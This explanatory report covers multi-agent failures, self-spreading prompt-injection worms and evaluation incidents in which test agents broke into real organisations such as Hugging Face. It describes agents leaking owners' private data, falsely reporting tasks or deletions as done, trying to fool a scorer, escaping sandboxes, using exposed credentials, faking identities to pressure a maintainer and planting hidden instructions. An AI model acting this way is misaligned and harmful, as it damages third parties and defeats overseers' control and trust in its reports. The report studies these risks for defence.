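The agent could have prevented this by rereading the limit immediately before accepting, seeing that $15,000 was more than the current $10,000, and stopping to ask. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent seek confirmation before it commits to a final deal. They also suggest that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before closing, which could expose a disagreement about the meaning of "delivery". Here the two statements would have matched, because both agents agreed on the price. The confirmation needed to come from the company's own system or staff, because only they had the new limit.

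The company can therefore add the check without the supplier's cooperation. The marketplace can offer a second chance through a clearance period, a delay before the deal becomes final. If the agent does the final check, the limit could still change in the brief gap before the agent commits to the purchase. The company can close this gap by having the access-control system approve the purchase, so that the check and the commitment happen in one step.

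Shekkizhar and colleagues report related failures in experiments. Agents acted on lapsed approvals, and price ceilings and approval requirements could disappear or change when one agent passed work to another. If the purchasing agent hands the final negotiation to a second agent without including the price limit, the second agent can't check the price against that limit unless it can look it up itself.

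### Two weeks with six agents

Researchers wrote the tasks for these experiments in advance. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less scripted test, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks dealing with six agents and trying to make them fail. The team set up the agents in February 2026 using OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, and gave them email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

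The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people other than their owners, even when the requests did nothing for the owners. After one researcher invented an urgent deadline, an agent called Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number from its fictional owner's email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank details and medical information included. The researchers had planted the data.

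An agent could also harm its owner while trying to help someone else. A researcher told the agent Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with her approval it reset its email setup. This cut off its access to its mail. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Some activity had no planned end. One agent kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had given it a rule for when to stop. In a test, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages and always add a question. The first version of the paper reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days, but Shapira and colleagues later wrote on the project's website that the agents ended it themselves after about an hour. The agents also started background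 programs with no stopping condition and then reported those tasks as complete.

People can also mistake ordinary activity for a runaway loop. In an earlier incident, the agents' owner saw a long exchange, panicked and shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The agents behaved well in several tests. One refused to pass a malicious announcement to other agents, even after the researcher disguised the instructions. Agents also refused to fake an email's sender or alter stored messages. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira did it. When the two later exchanged information, Doug warned Mira, without being prompted about the request, that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to be more careful.

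Doug and Mira correctly rejected one impersonation attempt, but the way they checked it was unreliable. A researcher emailed both agents, claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents checked the claim by asking the chat account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. A real impostor would have given the same reassuring answer. The agents then treated their agreement as extra confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

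Shapira and colleagues tested whether such vulnerabilities exist, not how often they cause failures. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and an agent that resisted one attempt might give in to the next. Several people failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also had unusually broad permissions, and the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The study is better evidence about outsiders who deal with someone else's agent than about agents of different owners, because Doug and Mira had the same owner, and Ash and Flux seem to have shared an owner too.

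### Better models or built-in checks?

If these failures come from weak models, they should become rarer as models improve. The best evidence for this view is a simulated vehicle market in which Shekkizhar and colleagues encouraged buyers' agents to collude. Some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. In one run, agents using OpenAI and xAI models agreed on which buyer would make the offer, but two Claude agents declined, and one called the plan bid rigging. Without the encouragement, no model colluded. The harness may explain part of the difference between models, but the market's rules cannot, since all the buyers faced the same ones. The researchers also list the model as a place to intervene for more than half of their 20 failure modes.

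The agents Doug and Mira ran on the same model but responded differently to the same request. A company that knows which model its counterparty's agent uses therefore still cannot be sure how that agent will act.

The strongest evidence for building checks into the exchange itself is that agents did not recheck claims. This was true of every model in the experiment, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than the models in *Agents of Chaos*. Agents tested claims reliably only where the procedure required it. In one scenario, an agent had to approve another's software model for release, and the procedure automatically compared the model's output with the expected values. The first version failed by a wide margin, but later versions matched the expected values, and the agent approved the release. In sealed-bid auctions, the rule was that the highest authorised bid wins, so deceptive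 buyers lost to honest ones even if nobody detected the deception.

A warning has much less effect when the procedure does not enforce it. In another release task, a security agent tried to block an update because it could not rule out a malicious component. The release agent, following private instructions, withheld the file that would have shown whether the update contained one, and approved the update anyway. It could do this because the release system did not require the security agent's consent. A more capable model in the security role would not have changed the outcome, since the security agent had already judged the risk correctly.

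Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by separating failures that better engineering could fix from those that follow from how language models work. A model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, and naming the owner in its settings does not prove who is writing. This also makes prompt injection possible, where an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. A better model may be harder to fool, but it still needs an outside way to confirm who sent a message.

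The evidence favours built-in checks for requirements that can be stated exactly, such as a spending limit, a postcode or a required approval. These checks have to cover what the messages mean, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that changing the messaging channel made no consistent difference. They propose standard fields for what an agent can do, where a claim came from and what the recipient may disclose. Decisions about how much to reveal in a negotiation are harder to reduce to a rule and depend more on the model. Someone also has to run the checks. A marketplace can require them of every trader, but in an open environment each company can add them only to its own side.

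A simpler remedy may be to tell agents to verify important claims at the source. The finding about rechecking covers only what agents did on their own initiative, so it doesn't show how they would respond to such an instruction. The wording of a task strongly affected whether agents contacted each other, and it might also affect whether they check claims.

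## How does a harmful instruction spread from one owner's agents to another's?

When the merchant's agent misstated its stock of tents, the only damage was one lost sale. A harmful instruction can spread much further, because an agent that follows it may also pass it on to agents with other owners. Self-copying programs were already spreading between separately owned computers in 1988.

### The Morris worm

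On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from one machine to another. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford calls the Morris worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Internet consisted of more than 500 independently run networks and that nobody managed the whole.

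According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeal judgment that upheld Morris's conviction, he wanted to demonstrate security weaknesses with a worm that would spread widely without disturbing anyone's work. The worm therefore checked whether a machine already had a copy, and normally left the machine alone if it did. But Morris worried that other programmers would make their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

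He had underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. If it arrived 70 times in a night, the rule would add about ten copies. Each copy also tried to spread, so the worm reached other machines more often. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) suggests that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies. This was a feedback loop like the ones between pricing bots, except that one person had written every program in it.

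Accounts differ on how the worm's copies checked for one another. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) writes that one in seven copies never checked for others, and that this was probably the main cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis also found that the check often failed if several copies arrived within seconds of each other or if the machine was slow, and that a copy due to quit kept running for some time first. An overloaded machine was therefore worse at getting rid of extra copies. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine rose to 100 within about an hour, while the normal evening load was below 10.

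The worm destroyed no files, but it slowed or crashed many machines. Nobody knows how many it reached. Newspapers reported about 6,000, a figure apparently extrapolated to the whole Internet from an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford similarly estimated fewer than 3,000, or less than 5% of machines. The GAO said there was no official count partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

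When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The overloaded network delayed the message for more than a day, and many sites couldn't receive it because they had shut down their email for protection. The worm and another break-in that month led to the founding of CERT, a team to coordinate the response to such emergencies.

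### How text becomes an instruction

The Morris worm depended on flaws in particular programs, and programmers at Berkeley published fixes within about two days. Prompt injection is harder to fix, because a model receives its owner's instructions and outside text in the same form. The harness can label the outside text, but the model still has to decide what to do with it. A sales agent that ignored every outside request would be useless, because it has to act on buyers' messages. A buyer may ask it to resend a quote but not to send the customer list, and the two requests look much alike.

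Microsoft Research describes the weakness as behavioural. Because agents follow instructions from other agents and forward messages, an instruction can copy itself even if the software has no bug. A prompt injection that makes one agent leak a file harms that agent's owner. It becomes a worm when it also makes the agent put the instruction where other agents will read it.

In the server purchase, the instruction could spread from one owner's agents to another's in three ways. The purchasing agent could repeat it in a direct message to the sales agent, which might repeat it to other buyers. It could also come from a shared tool or shared data. If someone tampers with the comparison tool in the public directory, every agent that consults the tool receives the same text, including agents whose owners have never dealt with each other. Many agents could also read the instruction in a public signal,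 such as a product review or forum post, whose author need not know any of them.

An owner's options depend on the route the instruction takes. The supplier can block a buyer whose agent sends harmful messages, but that does not stop a poisoned tool. Withdrawing the tool protects only the agents that have not used it yet. An agent that has already followed the instruction may keep it. *AgentWorm* (2026), an experimental study first released as *ClawWorm*, describes an agent saving a harmful message among its own standing instructions. The software loads these every time the agent starts, and the agent does not recheck whether they are legitimate. The instruction therefore survives a restart, unlike the Morris worm, which disappeared when the machine was switched off.

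### From two demonstrations to a network of agents

Researchers first demonstrated self-copying prompts in 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites two papers from that year. *Here Comes the AI Worm*, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, studied worms that spread between AI applications without a user clicking on anything, and *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, studied agents working together in one system. Later studies examined agents more like those people now use. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* covers worms that cross from one agent platform to another, and *AgentWorm* covers repeated attempts by an infected agent to infect others. An agent that refuses at first may comply later, when the request comes in different words or through another channel.

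Microsoft's trial with more than 100 agents is more informative about networks because the agents had already been talking to each other for weeks and had built up reputations. They ran on several generations of OpenAI models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send direct messages, trade goods and make payments. As basic protections, the platform limited tool use, made every agent wait 30 minutes between posts, and removed access to certain tools from agents with poor reputations.

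In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message, asking for private data about its principal and telling it to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group disclosed the data and forwarded the message, each choosing the next recipient itself. After six steps the message returned to the first agent. It kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made over 100 calls to language models at their principals' expense.

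Six agents are too few to estimate how often this would work. If each agent independently had a 70% chance of complying, all six would still comply about 12% of the time. The result does show that the attack, once started, needed no further help from the researchers.

An instruction can also spread without anyone copying its text. In another test, the researchers asked one agent, on a false pretext, to question a second agent and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request, and over five messages the second agent revealed its principal's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact. The researchers never contacted the second agent directly, and a filter that searched its incoming messages for their original wording would have found nothing.

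Public posts reached more agents. The researchers got one agent to post a false warning that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented further evidence. One agent that objected to the accusations received more downvotes than upvotes. The false belief that spread here is less dangerous than a command to disclose data, but either could spread through the same forum.

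Checking with other agents did not reliably help. The researchers ran a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent ones. They used three accounts to contact agents about an invented audit, citing the other two accounts as confirmation each time. Many agents complied. One summarised its private conversations with five others, and another added text from the attackers to its own standing instructions.

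### Early signs of resistance

A few agents on the platform became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One, whose only relevant instruction was to protect its principal's data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Microsoft Research thinks the discussion of earlier attacks had spread a norm that some agents adopted before they encountered an attack themselves.

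If so, the forum helped to spread both the attacks and the defence. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't report how often agents refused before and after the post, and they had no comparison group of agents that had not seen it. The agents may instead have refused because the attacks had become familiar. More warnings also don't always help, since the false accusation was itself presented as a security warning. Some agents showed a more useful habit in the audit test, where they refused to accept agreement among several accounts as proof.

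### When does an instruction spread?

Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. If a compromised agent reaches *k* others, and each accepts the instruction with probability *p*, then *R* = *kp*.

Suppose *k* is 8 and *p* is 0.2, so *R* is 1.6. The first agent compromises 1.6 others on average, these compromise 2.56 more, and the tenth round adds about 110. If better models halve the acceptance probability to 0.1, *R* falls to 0.8 and each round adds fewer agents on average than the one before. The expected total number of compromised agents, including the first, is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

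Filtering some of the agents can have the same effect. If a perfect filter protects a share *f* of them, *R* becomes 1.6(1 − *f*), which falls below 1 once *f* exceeds 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%. The instruction then dies out even if most agents are unprotected, because it reaches too few of them to keep spreading. Each owner that installs a filter therefore also protects other owners' agents, which gives individual owners less reason to pay for one.

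In the Microsoft relay, every agent complied, but each forwarded the message to only one other, so *R* could not exceed 1. The message therefore went round in a loop without multiplying. If each agent had forwarded it to two new agents, and all had complied, the number of agents receiving it would have doubled at every step.

*R* is an average, and chance matters a great deal at the start. Even with *R* at 1.6, there is a 17% chance that all of the first eight agents refuse (0.8⁸), and about a 30% chance that the spread eventually dies out without intervention. A company therefore learns little about whether its network is safe from releasing one harmless test message that fails to spread.

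### Where the simple calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the network is large and that each compromised agent makes one attempt on each of eight agents that have not yet seen the instruction. It also assumes that all the agents accept with the same probability, independently of one another, and that nobody intervenes. The filter is assumed never to fail, and the agents that have it are assumed to be chosen at random. Real networks will break most of these assumptions, and the resulting errors can be large.

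Repeated attempts undo much of the benefit of better models. At an acceptance probability of 0.1, an agent that receives two independent attempts gives in to at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. *R* is then 1.52, almost its original value. The true figure depends on how much the second attempt differs from the first. An identical request might get the same refusal, but Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

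Filters also miss some harmful instructions. If a filter catches 80% of them, the share of agents that need the filter rises from 37.5% to about 47%. If it catches only 30%, *R* is still 1.12 even when every agent has the filter. An owner who knows how many agents have a filter, but not how well it works on reworded instructions, cannot tell whether the network is past the threshold.

Uneven networks change the result even more. If 90 agents each reach 4 others and 10 busy agents each reach 44, the average is still 8. But if the busy agents also receive proportionately more messages, an instruction is much more likely to land on one of them. The agents it lands on reach 26 others on average, which makes *R* about 5.2 in the early rounds. Random filtering would have to cover about 81% of agents to bring *R* below 1. Filtering just the 10 busy agents would reduce *R* to about 0.36, because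 the other 90 have few contacts and send more than half of their messages to protected agents.

In an open environment, the busy agent might belong to a marketplace or to a popular service that thousands of buyers consult. The agent's owner is in the best position to stop an instruction from spreading, but would have to pay for the filter while much of the benefit went to other people's agents.

Sharing a model weakens the assumption that agents respond independently. An acceptance probability of 0.2 could mean that each agent accepts a message one time in five, or that one message in five works on every agent using a certain model and the rest work on none. In the second case, if all the agents use that model, four messages don't spread and the fifth spreads with *R* at 8. The average acceptance rate is the same in both cases, but an attacker who can keep trying new messages needs only one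 that works. Real agents fall between these cases, as Doug and Mira's different responses to the same request showed.

How far the Morris worm spread depended heavily on how alike the machines were. It could infect only two types of machine, and the University of Pennsylvania had none that were vulnerable. The university's logs later showed 210 failed attempts in 12 hours. At the research institute SRI, the worm infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines in one centre. At MIT's Statistics Center, staff could not get rid of it because their own machines kept reinfecting each other. A single infection rate for the Internet does not show these differences between sites.

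A poisoned tool can do widespread harm even when *R* is below 1. Suppose 200 agents use the comparison tool and each accepts its hidden instruction with probability 0.1. The tool compromises about 20 of them directly. If *R* among agents is 0.8, each of those 20 leads to an average of 5 compromised agents, including itself, for a total of about 100 if the chains do not overlap. Keeping *R* below 1 stops an outbreak from growing indefinitely, but its size also depends on how many agents the source reached at the start. Similarly, a public post that 1,000 agents read can compromise two of them even if 99.8% refuse its instruction.

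### Experiments and the outside world

The evidence that instructions can copy themselves between agents comes from experiments. Microsoft ran its experiment on a platform isolated from outside systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports work in controlled research environments, and its researchers told the maintainers of the affected software about their findings. These studies show that such worms can work on agents similar to those in use, but not whether one has passed between the agents of unrelated organisations in ordinary business or how quickly it would spread.

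Evidence from outside the laboratory concerns simpler problems. Microsoft Research mentions an early social network for agents that attracted tens of thousands of them within days and soon filled with spam and scams. Those agents had many different owners, but spam can spread without copying itself, because a sender can keep posting it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, lists prompt injection and a flood of malicious applications on AI platforms among the emerging threats.

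Malicious entries in a directory of tools or skills (packages that give an agent a new ability) are dangerous even if their instructions never spread between agents. The number of entries doesn't measure the direct harm, which depends on how many agents used them. An outbreak also requires those agents to pass the instruction on. To confirm that this had happened, investigators would need to trace the instruction from one owner's agent to another's and see what the second agent did with it. That requires records from both owners, and in the Microsoft questionnaire test even the target's own messages contained no sign of who had started the exchange. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

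The shortage of connections between agents may currently do more to prevent outbreaks than the agents' own judgement. Reid and colleagues found few organisations that deliberately link their agents to anyone else's, which keeps *k* small for most corporate agents. Personal agents that read public forums and install tools from open directories are probably more exposed. If an agent has a 0.2 probability of accepting an instruction it receives, the instruction can start to spread once each compromised agent reaches more than five others (*k* > 5).

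## Why do agents enter systems they were never given access to?

An agent can harm another owner's network even if nobody has planted an instruction in anything it reads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had told them which flaw to exploit in each practice target, and no person asked them to attack another company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

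OpenAI's technical report gives the company's account of the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The main outside review is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it reasons towards its next step. Statements about what the agents "knew" or "believed" are based on this text.

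The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of secret data, called the flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they used any other approach. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

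From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let many of them run for days. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw they named did not lead to the flag. The isolation failed, and agents looking for a way around these tasks found each other and reached the internet. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore started looking for ways to fool the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

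The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrator-level control in several groups of machines. In total, they ran commands on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some internal data, including a large private file from a user's account.

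Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. When the company wrote it, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI later found that agents had changed one private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's released software.

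The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform was unaffected. At another firm, which OpenAI does not name, the agents stored stolen material in a user's account and apparently did no further damage. Separately, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

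About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, but they included nearly all of those in contact with each other at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway because they expected the research into fooling the scorer to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

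OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that went online to find solutions to their tasks. METR found that they were looking more for clues about the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat, but METR's better explains why they attacked Hugging Face when they already had the flags.

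Many transcripts were so long that METR's investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. This weakens METR's findings, because the agents made errors and METR suspects that they were too charitable. One summarised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

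### Other tests that reached real organisations

The intrusion prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a flag. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the internet was available.

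In the first case, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm of the three cases. In each run the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

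In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry where programmers download code. Early in the run it noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known existed when it published the package. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

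In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its practice target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta said that an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a cybersecurity test and that the model hacked another company. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed that company's internal systems. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks such cases on his weblog, quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.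 These cases are weaker evidence of a tendency shared by the three developers' models than the number of companies might suggest, because Irregular was involved in all of them. A single kind of set-up error may explain how most of the models got online.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they would have what a capable human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI too had switched off the developers' filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the institute's technical report, that AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

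In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

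The same agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. All of these agents belonged to one test, so the behavior did not spread between unrelated owners. But it happened on the public internet, unlike the experiments with self-copying instructions.

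### Recurring causes

All of the cases with detailed first-hand accounts gave agents a result to obtain, usually a flag. The other likely causes varied.

| Case | Blocked or impossible task | Live system mistaken for a simulation | Exposed credentials | Findings shared between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, for many agents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Practice target hard to reach | At first | Not reported | Not reported |
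| Claude Mythos 5's package | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's research model | Practice target out of reach | For most of the run | Yes | Not reported |
| AISI's test | Hard, and some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Unclear | Not reported | Yes |

An agent scored only on its result has no reason to stop when the permitted route fails. Suppose a task earns 1 point for the flag and 0 otherwise. If the permitted route cannot work, an agent that follows the rules scores 0. A forbidden route that works with probability *q* has an expected score of *q*, which is above 0 however small *q* is. If the tester adds a check that disqualifies a fraction *d* of the successful cheats, the expected score falls to *q*(1 − *d*), which is still above 0 unless the check catches every one. The check also gives the agent a reason to defeat it. At Hugging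 Face, agents started large projects to fool the scorer merely because they believed there was a check.

Partial credit for stopping could reverse this. If an agent earns *r* points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, reporting is the better choice whenever *r* is above *q*(1 − *d*). With *q* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.5, any credit above 0.1 is enough. But the tester has to know which tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include any, and METR points out that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

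A model doesn't need to make this calculation during a task, because training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. In one example OpenAI found in its training records, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time on a practice social media site, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received the reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

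Impossible tasks appear to have strongly influenced the agents at Hugging Face. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Time may explain part of this difference, because agents presumably work longer when they are stuck, and OpenAI found that working longer made an agent more likely to join the exchange. In some of AISI's runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an impossible task isn't a necessary condition.

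The mistaken belief that they were in a simulation best explains the behaviour of Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model. Anthropic notes that simulated exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not have shown them their mistake. But the agents at Hugging Face recognised that their attack was out of bounds, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. Telling agents the truth about their environment would help, but these last two cases suggest that it would not always be enough.

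Exposed credentials make an intrusion easier and make it harder to tell whether access was permitted, because having a credential does not prove that its owner agreed to its use. In the Hugging Face case, somebody had left users' credentials in public, and an agent belonging to a second organisation used them to break into a third organisation's systems. OpenAI could not withdraw those credentials itself, and Hugging Face could not tell from a valid credential alone that the wrong party was using it.

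When agents share what they find, all of them can use one agent's rare discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working credential. An average of 1.2 agents will have one if they are isolated, but if they share, there is about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) that all 1,200 will. At Hugging Face, the proportion of communicating agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read internal files.

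The agents also assigned work to each other. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and METR thinks the agents may have treated such requests as instructions. This resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the first message.

### From tests to ordinary use

Agents in ordinary use rarely work under these conditions. They have safety filters, most of their tasks don't involve hacking, and few run for days. OpenAI repeated part of its test with the same harness and standing instructions that its customers' agents have. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the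 behaviour it found, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

These findings are reassuring, though the first two come from companies assessing their own products. Even after a hundredfold reduction, there could be many break-ins if agents run enough tasks. If one test run in 1,000 led to a break-in before the reduction, the new rate would be one in 100,000. At a million comparable tasks a day, that would still mean ten break-ins daily. Most everyday tasks are much less likely to lead to a break-in than a hacking test, but nobody has published a rate for them.

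In two incidents recorded during OpenAI's training in May 2026, agents sought unauthorized access while doing ordinary work. One had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. After trying for a long time, it attempted to break into an internal service to get internet access. In another training run, an agent was missing a protein data file and used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it. Although both agents lacked the safeguards of a released product, neither had been given a hacking task.

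Deployed agents often encounter missing files and expired logins. Suppose the purchasing agent has to confirm the servers' delivery date on the supplier's website by Friday, and its login stops working. It should report the problem to the company. An agent that has learned to work around such obstacles might instead use a login that one of the supplier's employees left in a public document. A filter that looks for hacking requests might not catch this, because the company only asked the agent to buy servers, and the supplier's log would show a valid login.

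The agent Ash improvised in a similar way outside a hacking test. It could not delete a single message, so it reset its email setup, but it stayed within systems it had permission to use.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, suggests that personal agents could also communicate through email, workplace chat and shared documents, much as OpenAI's test agents pooled their findings through a shared service. He thinks this would provide the ingredients for a worm. But personal agents have less in common than the test agents, which mostly ran on one model and were trying to fool the same scorer, so a discovery by one was useful to hundreds. An agent booking a holiday gains little from what another has learned about buying servers, unless it is something as widely useful as a working credential.

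### Did the agents go "rogue"?

News reports often call these agents rogue. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) uses the word for the incidents at all three companies, and *AI agents went rogue again* (Scientific American) uses it for AISI's test. The word can mean that an agent escaped its operator's control or that it pursued aims of its own. OpenAI's agents did escape its control. The evidence that agents pursued their own aims is weak, since Anthropic saw no sign of a model doing so and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the challenge.

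In the Hugging Face case, the victim reported the break-in to the police before it knew which model was responsible. That is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt, which some commentators suspected, according to Pinsent Masons.

The more serious dispute is over where the fault lies. Some blame the models' dispositions, meaning tendencies that appear across many situations, while others blame ordinary failures in how people specified the tasks and built the test environments. Anthropic calls its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned but attributes this to a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks and messages from other agents.

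Engineering alone does not seem to explain the behaviour, because models in the same set-up acted differently in AISI's test. Two of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5. That implies that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained such actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the other five models' 44. The comparison is rough, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Still, it is difficult to explain the difference by the internet connection, which every agent had. Engineering is also a poor explanation for the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents had clear instructions about which flaw to use and broke out of their isolation instead of finding an open connection.

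The case for dispositions also has a difficulty, because the behaviour changes so much with the conditions. OpenAI's production instructions and harness reduced it a hundredfold. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 did not. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference because the models faced different scenarios.

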